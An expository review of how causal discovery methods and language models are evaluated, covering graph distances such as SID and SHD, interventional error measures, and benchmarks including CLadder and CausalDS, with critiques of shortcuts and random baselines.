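A mathematical metric is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025) explain in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* that SID violates all three conditions. Averaging the two directions makes SID symmetric, but it can still violate the triangle inequality. They give an example with three graphs where the detour is 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 and the direct distance is 9. They propose a true metric that counts the smallest steps between one graph's causal model and another's. For fully directed graphs without hidden variables, it reduces to a version of SHD.

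An asymmetric distance seems harmless for scoring a recovered graph against a known true graph, because the two graphs play different roles. The triangle inequality matters more for other uses, such as proving that an estimate approaches the truth as the amount of data grows.

*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) generalizes SID by counting how often an analyst would be wrong if they followed a fixed rule for getting effects from a graph. In SID, the analyst adjusts for parents. In another version, the analyst concludes that i has no effect on j if the estimated graph has no directed path from i to j, and otherwise adjusts for all direct and indirect causes of i. This version still gives the graph without X → Y one error, but the error is now about the effect of treatment on recovery, which removes the oddity.

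A third version uses the adjustment set that gives the most precise estimates, which tends to include other causes of the outcome. The graph without Z → X then gives the correct treatment effect, because it still includes severity as a cause of recovery and the analyst adjusts for it. The graph still gets two errors, both about the effects of severity. So whether a graph gives the right treatment effect can depend on how the analyst chooses the adjustment set.

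The choice of rule can also change the score greatly. Suppose that in the true graph each of 20 variables affects all the later ones, and the estimate is a simple chain in the same order. A formula derived by Henckel and colleagues gives an SID of 324 out of a possible 380. The version that adjusts for all earlier causes gives 0, because the chain has the causal order right.

All these distances treat an error as all or nothing. Dhanakshirur and colleagues propose a continuous version of SID that measures how far apart the interventional distributions are. In their example, one variable affects an outcome ten times as strongly as another does. Leaving out either arrow gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 1, but the continuous distance is 0.23 for the weak arrow and 0.39 for the strong one. The continuous distance has to be estimated from data, however, so it depends on the sample and the estimation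 method as well as the graph. The standard SID also assumes there are no hidden confounders. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) proposes a distance for graphs that have them.

Few researchers directly check predictions about interventions. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers from major machine-learning conferences. Every study that used simulated data compared graphs, and only 9% tested predictions about unseen interventions.

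### Arrows that observation leaves undirected

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables. We cannot tell such graphs apart from observations alone without further assumptions. For example, X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are correlated but become independent once we know Z. The collider X → Z ← Y implies that X and Y are independent but become correlated once we know Z, so we can distinguish it from the other three using observational data. In general, two graphs are equivalent when they have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not directly connected.

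In the patient graph, every variable is connected to every other, so it has no colliders of that kind. There are six ways to direct the three connections without making a cycle, and all six graphs are equivalent. Their SIDs range from 0 to 6, so a system that picked one at random might get a perfect score or the worst possible one.

The usual solution is to draw an arrow only where every equivalent graph has the same arrow, and to leave the other edges as plain lines. The result is called a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG). For the patient records, the CPDAG consists of three plain lines.

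An experiment can show the directions of the three edges. If setting treatment (X) changes recovery (Y) but not severity (Z), two of the edges must be X → Y and Z → X. The third must be Z → Y, because Y → Z would complete a cycle.

The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, looks for a CPDAG. It starts with every pair of variables connected, removes a connection when the two variables are independent given some set of others, and then directs the connections whose direction the remaining pattern determines. Peters and Bühlmann tested it on simulated data with five variables and 100 records. A random graph scored better than PC by SHD in only 8 of 100 runs, but it scored better than the worst member of PC's equivalence class by SID in 77 runs. They take this as a sign that PC finds connections more reliably than directions.

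Henckel and colleagues' distances can also compare two CPDAGs, treating "this effect cannot be determined" as an answer that may be right or wrong. This suits an analyst who wants to know which effects can be determined from the data, but it can hide errors in the graph. If no effect can be determined from either CPDAG, the distance between them is zero even if they share no connections.

A fair test should therefore separate finding the connections, directing the arrows that observations settle, and using interventions to direct the rest.

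### The Active Causal Discovery Benchmark

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) presents such a test. Each problem is a hidden structural causal model with four to seven variables and five to nine arrows. Every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise, and there are no hidden confounders. The variables have no meaningful names, so a system can't answer by recalling facts about them.

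The system first gets 15 to 50 observed records. It can then set one variable at a time to a value of its choice, and each intervention returns 10 to 25 new records. Its budget is the minimum number of interventions needed to determine every arrow, plus up to two extra. Finally, it submits a graph, which may include undirected connections.

The scores come in three layers:

- The observational layer compares the submission with the true CPDAG. One F1 score covers the connections, ignoring direction, and another covers the arrows that observations settle.
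- The graph layer compares it with the true graph, using SHD and the precision, recall and F1 of directed arrows. An undirected line earns no credit for direction.
- The efficiency layer divides the smallest sufficient number of interventions by the number used, with a maximum of 100%.

Deb and colleagues tested two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the "raw" condition the models had only the data, and in the "tools" condition they could also run statistical tests. For comparison, the researchers extended PC with a simple rule for interventions. The rule picks the variable with the most undirected connections, sets it well above its mean, and checks which of its neighbors move. These are the results with interventions allowed:

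| Method | Connection F1 | Directed precision | Directed recall | Directed F1 | SHD | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with greedy interventions | 62.1% | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, raw | 56.3% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools | 62.7% | 46.0% | 22.7% | 28.0% | 8.06 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, raw | 58.8% | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 | 92.7% |
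| GPT-5.4, tools | 40.0% | 48.0% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 6.58 | 100% |
| Random graphs | 46.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 | n/a |

PC's lead over Sonnet in directed F1 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.025), but the test used only six difficulty levels with eight graphs each, and one prompt design for each model. Sonnet did better than PC on the two levels with only 15 observed records. Both companies have since released newer models, so the table doesn't show what current systems can do.

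### Density leakage

The random graphs scored higher than GPT-5.4, even though no data went into them. Deb and colleagues call the cause "density leakage". If the true graph has many arrows, a random graph will contain many of them by luck.

The size of this effect depends on the density ρ, the share of all pairs of variables that are connected in the true graph. A random arrow joins a connected pair with probability ρ and points the right way half of the time, so it is right with probability ρ/2. If the true graph has k arrows and the guess has m, the expected directed F1 is ρm/(m + k). The benchmark's graphs have densities of 83%, 60% and 43%. Its random baseline picks m uniformly at random between zero and the maximum, and averaging the formula over those values gives about 23.5%, close to the measured 23.6%.

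The formula also shows that more arrows give a higher expected score. Connecting every pair, in a random order, would score 36.3% on average, which is higher than either language model scored with interventions. A system can therefore score more than 23.6% by guessing. Deb and colleagues found that sparser graphs reduced their random baseline's score to 16.9%, and they plan to recalibrate the benchmark.

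The problem also arises outside this benchmark. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) gives an example with five variables and eight true arrows. Random graphs with seven arrows had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75, ignoring direction. For such guesses, expected precision equals the density of the true graph and expected recall equals the density of the guess, however many variables there are. Petersen recommends reporting how well random guessing does alongside any result. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this by pairing each estimated graph with a random one that has the same number of arrows and reporting how often the random graph has an equal or better SHD.

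Correlation provides a tougher baseline. In a side experiment on three of the levels, Deb and colleagues gave the models only the correlations and standard deviations and told them to leave uncertain arrows undirected. The models scored 67% to 74% on connections and 0% on directed F1, because they directed nothing. If they had guessed each arrow's direction by coin flip, their expected directed F1 would have been about 35%, since half the guesses would have been right. A system that only finds correlated pairs and guesses the directions could therefore score higher than Sonnet's 31.7%.

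### What F1 and efficiency hide

PC and the language models made opposite kinds of mistakes. PC drew few arrows, most of them correct, while the models drew many connections that do not exist. SHD here is the number of true arrows a system failed to get right plus the number of false connections it added. The averages imply that PC added almost no false connections, Sonnet two or three per graph, and GPT-5.4 three or four. A scientist who can test only a few hypotheses would prefer PC's kind of error, while one screening for possible causes might prefer the models' kind. F1 combines both kinds of error into one number.

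Precision can also be misleading. Random arrows on these graphs are right only 29% of the time, but the random baseline's precision is 35.0%, about the same as Sonnet's. The higher figure makes sense only if an empty graph counts as 100% precise. Sonnet's arrows were therefore probably somewhat better than chance, and the high precision of cautious methods may be partly due to empty graphs.

The efficiency score rewards caution even more. Both models scored 100% when they had statistical tools, but Deb and colleagues found that the models rarely intervened, spending their turns on tests and then submitting few arrows. A system that immediately submits an empty graph also scores 100%. Its average SHD would equal the average number of true arrows, 6.83, which is better than Sonnet's 7.25.

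Comparing each method's results with and without interventions is more informative. PC's directed F1 was 13.6% from observations alone and 42.7% with interventions. Some of that gain comes from assigning directions at all, since assigning them at random to PC's connections would have scored about 31%. The remaining 12 points or so suggest that the interventions contained usable information about direction. GPT-5.4 without tools went from 22.6% to 22.9%, and Sonnet without tools fell from 36.1% to 31.7%. Sonnet with tools rose from 15.0% to 28.0%, but its precision dropped from 76.9% to 46.0%, so the main change may be that it guessed more often.

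Sonnet might also have reached 36.1% without interventions by using differences in variance, which requires no causal reasoning. Brouillard and colleagues describe earlier work showing that sorting variables by variance can recover the causal order in some simulated datasets. In such data, each variable adds its own noise to the variation it gets from its causes, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. The benchmark uses fairly strong effects and sets a single noise variance for each level. Peters and Bühlmann note that in linear models with equal noise variances, observations are enough to determine the whole graph, including arrows that a CPDAG leaves undirected. None of the benchmark's baselines sorts by variance, so the results do not show how well this method would score.

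## Scoring predicted effects and the steps of a causal analysis

People mostly want causal graphs to work out what a treatment, a price or a policy would do. A tester can instead ask a system for the effect directly and measure the error, which also works for systems that never produce a graph. But the tester has to find out the true effect, and a system can get the right number by the wrong method.

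### Four measures of error

The simplest measure is the ATE error, the gap between the predicted and true average treatment effect. In the patient example, a purely correlational predictor gives recovery rates of 58% with treatment and 72% without it, a predicted effect of −0.14. The true effect is +0.10, so the ATE error is 0.24.

Total variation distance (TV) compares whole distributions instead of averages. Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, proposed it as a score for causal models. For an intervention that sets X to x, the distance is

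TV = ½ Σ_y |P(Y = y | do(X = x)) − P̂(Y = y | do(X = x))|,

where P is the true distribution, P̂ is the predicted one, and the sum covers every possible outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With treatment, the correlational predictor's distance is ½(|0.70 − 0.58| + |0.30 − 0.42|) = 0.12. Without treatment, it is ½(|0.60 − 0.72| + |0.40 − 0.28|), which is also 0.12.

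Interventional log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the system gave to each outcome that followed an intervention. Higher values are better. A tester can calculate it from the individual results of a trial without knowing the true probabilities. The table gives the value each predictor would get in a large trial with two equal arms.

| Predictor | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | ATE error | TV in each arm | Log-likelihood |
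|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0 | −0.642 |
| Ignores treatment | 65% | 65% | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.647 |
| Correlational | 58% | 72% | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.674 |
| Right effect, wrong rates | 90% | 80% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.771 |

Squared error on the hospital's records ranked the first three predictors in the opposite order. The last predictor gets the effect right, but both its recovery rates are wrong by 20 points, which does not affect its ATE error. The log-likelihoods are hard to interpret on their own, because even the correct predictor scores −0.642 when outcomes are partly random.

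An average can also hide errors about who benefits. The usual measure of such errors is PEHE, short for precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects. If τ_i is the true effect on person i and τ̂_i is the predicted one, then for n people

PEHE = √( (1/n) Σ_i (τ̂_i − τ_i)² ).

Suppose a system predicts that treatment raises recovery by 50 points in severe cases and lowers it by 30 points in mild ones. These predictions average to the correct gain of 10 points, so the ATE error is zero. But the prediction for each group is off by 40 points, so the PEHE is 0.40.

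That calculation uses the average effect in each severity group as the true effect for every patient in it. A patient's own effect is the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. The two versions of the patient example would give the same results in every possible trial. If the same noise decides recovery with and without treatment, the treatment helps 10% of all patients and harms nobody. If the two noise terms are independent, it helps 24% and harms 14%. A system that predicts a gain of 0.10 for everyone has a PEHE of 0.30 in the first version and 0.61 in the second, so trial data alone cannot determine its PEHE.

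### Where the true answer comes from

In a simulation, the tester knows the true effect exactly and can even get individual effects by rerunning the same patient with the same noise. But Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, point out that simulated data tend to share the assumptions of the researcher who wrote the simulation, who often also invented the method under test. For example, a researcher whose algorithm outputs a causal graph will be inclined to simulate data from a causal graph. Simulated data also leave out any influence that nobody has thought of. A common compromise is to take patient characteristics from real records and simulate only the treatments and outcomes.

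A randomized trial measures effects in the real world, but it gives only an approximate average for people like its participants. With 500 patients in each arm, a trial of the invented treatment would have a standard error of 3 points, so a system that gave the correct answer, 10 points, would appear to be off by about 2.4 points on average.

Trial data are also too easy as test material, because a system that just compares the two groups' recovery rates gets the right answer. Testers therefore need data with confounding together with the results of an experiment on the same cases. Garant and Jensen produced both from software. Their procedure, using a Postgres database as the example, was as follows:

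1. Run every query under every combination of a few system settings, such as whether to use an index, and record outcomes such as running time.
2. Calculate the true effect of each setting from the complete results.
3. Keep only one run of each query, chosen with probabilities that depend on a feature of the query, in this case the number of rows it returns.
4. Give the method under test only the runs that remain, and compare its predicted effects with the true ones.

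The third step creates a confounder, since the number of rows can affect both the choice of setting and the running time. A single parameter controls the confounder's strength. When this parameter is zero, the sample amounts to a randomized trial, and when it is three or more, some queries almost always get the same setting.

This procedure assumes that one run does not affect the next, so the researchers had to clear caches and reset the system. It nearly reveals individual effects because the same query runs under both settings, but two identical runs can still differ. The confounding is still artificial because the researchers chose its form. The method being tested can also use data on the confounder, which analysts of hospital records often lack.

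### Graph scores and effect scores rank methods differently

Garant and Jensen compared three methods of causal discovery: PC; greedy equivalence search (GES), which looks for the graph with the best statistical score; and MMHC, which combines the two approaches. They used 30 random graphs with 14 variables and drew 5,000 records from each under three kinds of simulation. GES was consistently the best by total variation distance but did no better than the other two by the graph distances SHD and SID. In one kind of simulation, MMHC beat PC on both graph distances but was statistically tied with it on total variation distance.

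Their software data show part of the reason. SID ignores extra arrows, while SHD penalizes them as much as missing ones. Adding arrows from one setting to every outcome left SID at zero but made the predicted effects less precise. The median total distance, summed over settings and outcomes, was 0.17 with 473 Java projects and 0.06 with 5,000 database queries. When all of a setting's arrows were removed instead, the distances were 0.41 and 0.35. Extra arrows did some harm, especially in the smaller dataset, but much less than missing ones.

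As Garant and Jensen weakened the effects in their simulations, the graph distances got worse, because weak effects are harder to find. But total variation distance improved, because missing a weak effect makes a prediction only slightly worse.

Gentzel and colleagues found the same disagreement in another simulation, where SHD and total variation distance were only weakly correlated across the graphs that GES recovered. They also tested whether realistic synthetic data can replace real data. They fitted a causal model to each of three software datasets, generated synthetic data from it, and ranked the three methods on both the real and synthetic data. Some of the rankings matched for network requests, but they differed substantially for the database. The ranking on synthetic data also depended on which method had produced the model. In the earlier study, even the best method on the real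 database data did worse than the worst method on any of the synthetic versions.

Gentzel and colleagues surveyed 111 papers from 2014 to 2018, of which 91 reported an evaluation. Only 13 of these measured predicted effects of interventions, and only 6 did so on real data. In 16 of the 61 that used real data, researchers only judged whether the output looked plausible. Gentzel and colleagues recommend adding interventional measures and real data to the usual tests. Practice in causal discovery seems to have changed little since. A 2024 review by Brouillard and colleagues found a similarly low share, though the two surveys count slightly different things.

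The argument for scoring effects is convincing when someone will use the model to choose an action. But total variation distance depends on which interventions the tester picks, and it combines errors in the graph with errors in the fitted probabilities. A method can recover the right graph and still get a large distance because it had too few records to fit the probabilities. It can also get a small distance with the wrong graph if its predictions happen to be accurate for the interventions tested.

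### Right numbers from wrong designs

Suppose the doctors in the patient example had treated half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. Comparing treated with untreated patients would then give the correct gain of 10 points, even without adjusting for severity. A system that never adjusts for anything would get a perfect score on those records but give harmful advice about the original ones. A system that correctly adjusts for severity but reports "10" where the reference answer is 0.10 would have an ATE error of 9.9.

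Sawarni and colleagues (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, therefore score the design of an analysis separately from its result. Their test has 174 questions about 139 real datasets, taken from 73 research papers and three textbooks. For each question, the system has to name the research design, the exact quantity to estimate, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and any other elements the design needs. It also has to give an estimate with a standard error. Four designs cover all but one of the questions:

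- Conditional exogeneity means adjusting for recorded confounders, as in the patient example.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.
- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost.
- An instrumental variable affects the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment. One question uses random mailings that encouraged people to vote to find out whether voting in one election makes people vote in the next.

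OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which could run Python code, named the right design for 81.0% of the questions but got every part of the specification right for only 37.9%. In the paper's first version, from February 2026, these figures were 84% and 30%. 83.3% of the model's estimates fell within the reference answer's confidence interval, and only 2 of 174 had the wrong sign. Scoring only the estimates would therefore have missed most of the specification errors.

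| Design | Median error of estimate | Whole specification right | Right design | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional exogeneity | 4.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | 9.7% | 59.7% | 94.0% | 67 |
| Regression discontinuity | 21.0% | 11.4% | 95.5% | 44 |
| Instrumental variable | 50.1% | 36.4% | 86.4% | 22 |

The model was worst at recognizing conditional exogeneity, but its estimates were most accurate on the questions that involved it. In 24 of those 40 questions, all from one textbook dataset about home visits to infants, it mistook an observational study for a randomized trial and listed no variables to adjust for. That mistake apparently had little effect on accuracy in this dataset, but in the patient records it would have changed the estimated effect from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 14.

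The 37.9% figure probably exaggerates the model's weakness, however. In 28 of the 44 questions on regression discontinuity, the model called the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect", while the reference uses "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the first term for this quantity, so the difference seems to be one of vocabulary. Accepting the model's term would raise the overall figure to at most 54%. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have several defensible designs, but they give only one reference specification per question.

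The estimates may look more accurate than they are. Zero falls within the reference interval whenever the reference effect is not statistically significant, so the 83.3% should be compared with the score for always answering zero. To allow for unit errors, the scoring program can also multiply an answer by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 if that brings it closer to the reference. With this option on, a guess with the right sign but a random order of magnitude would have a median error of only about 52%.

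### Choosing the method and the variables

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) also scores the steps separately. Its more than 300 questions come from published studies, textbooks and simulations. It gives one score for choosing the right statistical method, one for choosing the treatment, outcome and control variables, and one for the estimate, which counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value.

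A tolerance of 5% suits a simulation with a known answer and plenty of data, but it is too strict for real studies. One question, about the effect of education on earnings, is based on a 1993 study by the economist David Card. He used the presence of a four-year college in a person's county as an instrumental variable, assuming that it affects wages only through education. The reference answer is 0.132, with a standard error of 0.049. An answer must be within 0.0066 of the reference to count as correct, even though the reference could easily be off by several times that much.

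The scores for method and variables are more informative. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to o3, picked the right outcome variable in real studies 93% to 95% of the time and the right treatment 78% to 84% of the time. Their accuracy was only 49% to 55% for control variables, and their scores for choosing the method ranged from 18% to 65%. The models, especially the smaller ones, often defaulted to ordinary regression. In Card's case, that means comparing the wages of people with more and less schooling, who may differ in many other ways.

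GPT-5-mini's score for choosing the method averaged 54% on real studies and 82% on both textbook and simulated questions. Memory of famous textbook examples can't be the main reason for the gap, because the model did equally well on simulated data it could not have seen. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap to real studies having more variables, messier data and more complex designs. All the models they tested are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

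*InterveneBench* (2026), a test of study design, criticizes *CauSciBench* for supplying the data in advance and focusing on calculation. This criticism is partly justified, because a system that receives Card's data gets a column showing whether there is a college nearby, and much of the originality of his study lay in thinking to use that variable.

### Grading the written analysis

A grader can read the whole analysis instead of checking parts of the answer against a reference. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a test called CausalPitfalls, which has 75 questions with 75 simulated datasets. They are grouped into 15 challenges, such as confounding, selection on a collider and effects that pass through intermediate steps, and each challenge has a rubric. For reversals like the one in the patient example, an answer gets full credit if it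 mentions the confounder, correctly describes the effect within the subgroups and says that the overall comparison is misleading. An answer that notices the discrepancy without adjusting for it gets partial credit.

The researchers tested ten models in two ways. In the direct condition, a model answered from the raw data, which had over 500 rows. In the code-assisted condition, it wrote a program to analyze the data and then interpreted the output. OpenAI's o4-mini did best in both, earning 40.7% of the available points directly and 43.0% with code. GPT-4.1 gained more from code, rising from 25.2% to 37.3%, but the small model Mistral-7b fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, largely because its programs often failed. Such differences help diagnose why a model loses points. GPT-4.1 evidently lost many points in the direct condition because it could not do the arithmetic on hundreds of rows, which is not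 a failure of causal reasoning.

Each challenge comes in five versions with fewer and fewer hints. The easiest names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. From the easiest versions to the hardest, o4-mini's score fell from 60.7% to 17.8% without code and from 56.7% to 32.8% with code. The easiest versions therefore mostly measure whether a model can carry out an analysis that someone else has designed. Some of the drop may instead come from the rubric, which gives points for discussing topics that the hints mention.

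Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. To check its scores, three doctoral students in statistics graded 150 of the answers by hand. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 11% of the maximum, which Du and colleagues consider close agreement. This agreement is close enough to distinguish o4-mini from Mistral-7b, but if GPT-4o consistently grades some styles of answer more leniently than others, smaller differences between models could be due to the grader.

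In a side experiment, the researchers tested whether a variable's name could outweigh the data. They simulated two datasets on a drink's health effects, one in which the drink was beneficial and one in which it was harmful. They presented each dataset twice, calling the drink "HealthPlus" one time and "UltraSugar" the other. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial whenever it was named HealthPlus and harmful whenever it was named UltraSugar. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four cases, regardless of the name or the data. All three models were right in two cases out of four, the same as guessing.

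### Recognizing that the data cannot answer the question

An analyst also has to notice when the available data cannot answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes such cases and, for those cases, gives credit only for declining to answer. Each problem has a hidden structural causal model, a dataset generated from it and an invented story that describes what affects what. In harder problems, several noisy measurements replace some of the variables, and only a small share of the rows also give the true values. Twelve AI agents took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a "hard" exam of 200.

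The agents correctly extracted the whole causal graph from the story in 606 of 612 attempts on the realistic exam. This is much easier than recovering a graph from data, because the stories give the direction of every effect. Deciding whether an effect could be identified was harder. On questions with a right-or-wrong answer, which include these decisions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the realistic exam and the other agents scored between 59% and 81%. Several agents that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

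The most common mistake was to claim that an instrumental variable made an effect identifiable. In one story, a subsidy influences whether farmers irrigate, and unrecorded soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrumental variable, but without further assumptions it does not determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion across all farms. If we make the common assumption that the subsidy never makes a farmer less likely to irrigate, it gives the average effect on farms that irrigate because of the subsidy.

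Declining to answer is therefore correct in *CausalDS*, but *CauSciBench* requires a number for Card's question about education, which has the same structure. The two tests are consistent only because their questions concern different quantities or allow different assumptions. A system that answers without saying which average it means could pass one test and fail the other with the same reasoning.

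For numerical answers, the error is |θ̂ − θ| / (1 + |θ|), where θ is the true value and θ̂ is the estimate. The 1 in the denominator keeps tiny effects from producing very large relative errors, but it also means a poor estimate of a small effect can have a low error. In the patient example, answering zero would give an error of 0.09. The best median error on the realistic exam was 0.08, though that figure covers many kinds of quantity, some of them probably much larger than the effect in the patient example.

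Some tasks ask for a 95% confidence interval. The score for an interval, where lower is better, is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. With the thousand patient records, a correlational analysis gives an interval from about −0.20 to −0.08. It misses the true effect of 0.10 by 0.18, so it scores about 7.4. Adjusting for severity gives an interval from about 0.04 to 0.16, which scores 0.13. The uninformative answer "between −1 and 1" scores 2, which is much better than the correlational analysis. More records would narrow the correlational interval around the wrong value and worsen its score to as much as 9.6. The final score divides these figures by 1 + |θ| and caps them at 10.

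On both exams, the agents' 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centered in the right place but too narrow. Measurement noise mainly affected the numerical answers. On the hard exam, the median error was five to fifteen times as large under the most severe noise as under the mildest, while scores on right-or-wrong questions changed by less than twenty points and in no consistent direction.

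*CausalDS* also combines everything into one number, which changes the ranking on the hard exam:

| Agent | Right-or-wrong questions | Median numerical error | Valid numerical answers | Combined score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 73.0% | 0.121 | 82.7 of 93 | 0.559 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 0.125 | 90.0 of 93 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.9% | 0.140 | 88.7 of 93 | 0.639 |
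| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% | 0.155 | 93.0 of 93 | 0.733 |

GPT-6 Astra was best at deciding what the data could answer but came fourth overall because its intervals were poor. By the formula, more than 90% of its combined score comes from numerical tasks. Wrongly declining a question adds a penalty of one point to the total before averaging, while a narrow interval in the wrong place can add ten. GLM 5.3 left about ten of the numerical tasks without a valid number, so part of its lead may come from skipping questions it would have answered badly.

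## Accuracy on causal questions, and how surface patterns inflate it

The most common way to test causal reasoning in language models is to ask them many questions with known answers and count how many they get right. CLadder, which Jin, Chen and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the most widely used question sets, with citations in more than 380 papers. The best models now score about 95% on it. But in an October 2026 audit, Clarke and colleagues got 87% with a simple classifier that used only surface features of the questions, such as their length and the order of their numbers.

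### How CLadder writes a question

CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions. It picks a question type, a causal graph and a set of probabilities, which together define a hidden structural causal model. It then works out the correct answer by formal rules and puts the question into words with a template. Because the program can generate new questions, testers can use ones that are new to every model.

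Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, reprint an item about an office. A CEO's decision influences both a director and a manager, and each of them influences whether an employee loses their job. The item gives the chance of dismissal in four situations, in this order:

| CEO's decision | Manager's choice | Chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Does not sign the letter | 43% |
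| Fire | Signs the letter | 81% |
| Do not fire | Does not sign the letter | 63% |
| Do not fire | Signs the letter | 98% |

It adds that the CEO decides to fire 26% of the time, and asks whether the manager's signature would decrease the chance of dismissal. The CEO's decision is a confounder, so the intended solution adjusts for it, as in the patient example: 0.26 × (0.81 − 0.43) + 0.74 × (0.98 − 0.63) ≈ 0.36. The signature raises the chance by about 36 points, so the answer is no. The printed solution is slightly wrong, at 38 points, but such errors don't affect a yes-or-no score.

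CLadder has ten types of question. The examples below use the patient story and the COVID testing story from earlier sections.

| Type | Rung | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | 1 | Do most patients recover? |
| Correlation | 1 | Do treated patients recover more often than untreated ones? |
| Explaining away | 1 | Among people who got tested, is severe illness less likely for healthcare workers? |
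| Average treatment effect | 2 | Would treating everyone raise the recovery rate? |
| Back-door adjustment | 2 | Should we compare recovery rates overall, or separately for severe and mild cases? |
| Collider bias | 2 | Healthcare work and severe illness correlate among people who got tested. Does the job affect severity? |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 3 | Would the treated patients have recovered less often without treatment? |
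| Natural direct effect | 3 | Does severity affect recovery other than by influencing treatment? |
| Natural indirect effect | 3 | Does severity affect recovery by influencing treatment? |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 3 | If the treatment always works, would this untreated patient have recovered with it? |

### Early scores and the "causal parrots" argument

In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 62%, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 70% when a prompt led it through the six steps of a causal analysis. In Corr2Cause, another test from 2023, models are told which variables correlate and must judge whether a causal claim follows. They did little better than chance. Also in 2023, Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots" that recite causal facts from their training text without inferring any themselves.

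Scores then rose quickly. Shrestha and colleagues gave 1,000 CLadder questions to 13 models, the newest from early 2025. The models averaged 84% on association, 84% on intervention and 67% on counterfactuals. The best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 97%, 87% and 82%.

The researchers also replaced the causes and effects in the questions with random four-letter words. Average accuracy over all three rungs fell only from 77% to 74%, whereas a model that could only recite facts would have dropped to about 50%. Recall of causal facts therefore explains little of these scores. But the templates and numbers stayed the same, so a model that had learned shortcuts based on those would also have kept its score.

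### Patterns that give the answer away

The simplest such shortcut works on questions about average treatment effects. In the office item, the first two numbers are 43% without the signature and 81% with it. A reader can answer no just by noticing that the second number is larger and that the question says "decrease", without looking at the graph or the other three numbers. Clarke and colleagues plotted the first two probabilities of every such item and found that comparing them separates yes answers from no answers almost perfectly, even in items that list seven probabilities. The same comparison works on questions about the effect of treatment on the treated.

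The shortcut is partly sound because both numbers describe cases in which the CEO decided to fire, so comparing them holds the confounder fixed. It fails only when the effect has a different sign in other groups. Suppose a treatment raised recovery by 10 points in severe cases and lowered it by 30 in mild ones. It would do harm on average in our patient population, but a system using the shortcut would call it helpful if the severe cases came first. CLadder evidently produces few such items. It also supplies recovery rates that are already split by the confounder, so it doesn't test whether a system would split them itself or make the mistake of comparing 58% with 72% in the patient records.

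In the "easy" version of the dataset, the generator's settings also give the causal mechanisms consistent directions across all 37 stories with real words. The settings for the "hard" version reverse those directions. Within either version, a model can often answer the question just by recognizing the story.

Collider items are even more predictable, because the generator doesn't calculate their answers. If the question asks whether X affects Y, the answer is always no, and if it asks whether X does not affect Y, the answer is always yes. Each item displays a correlation, but the answer doesn't depend on it. These answers are correct, because in this graph X and Y cause a common effect but don't affect each other. But a system that denied every causal effect would also get them all right.

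Clarke and colleagues also object that when the graph is a collider, questions about treatment effects always have the same answer, which follows from the graph alone. This objection is weaker because noticing that no path leads from X to Y is causal reasoning, although a model could also learn to associate the wording with the answer.

### What a random forest can score

To test how well such patterns alone predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on them. Its inputs included the number of characters, the first, second and last probabilities, some products and comparisons of these, and the presence of words such as "increase" and "not". It had no representation of the causal graph. They tested it only on questions held out from training.

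| Type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
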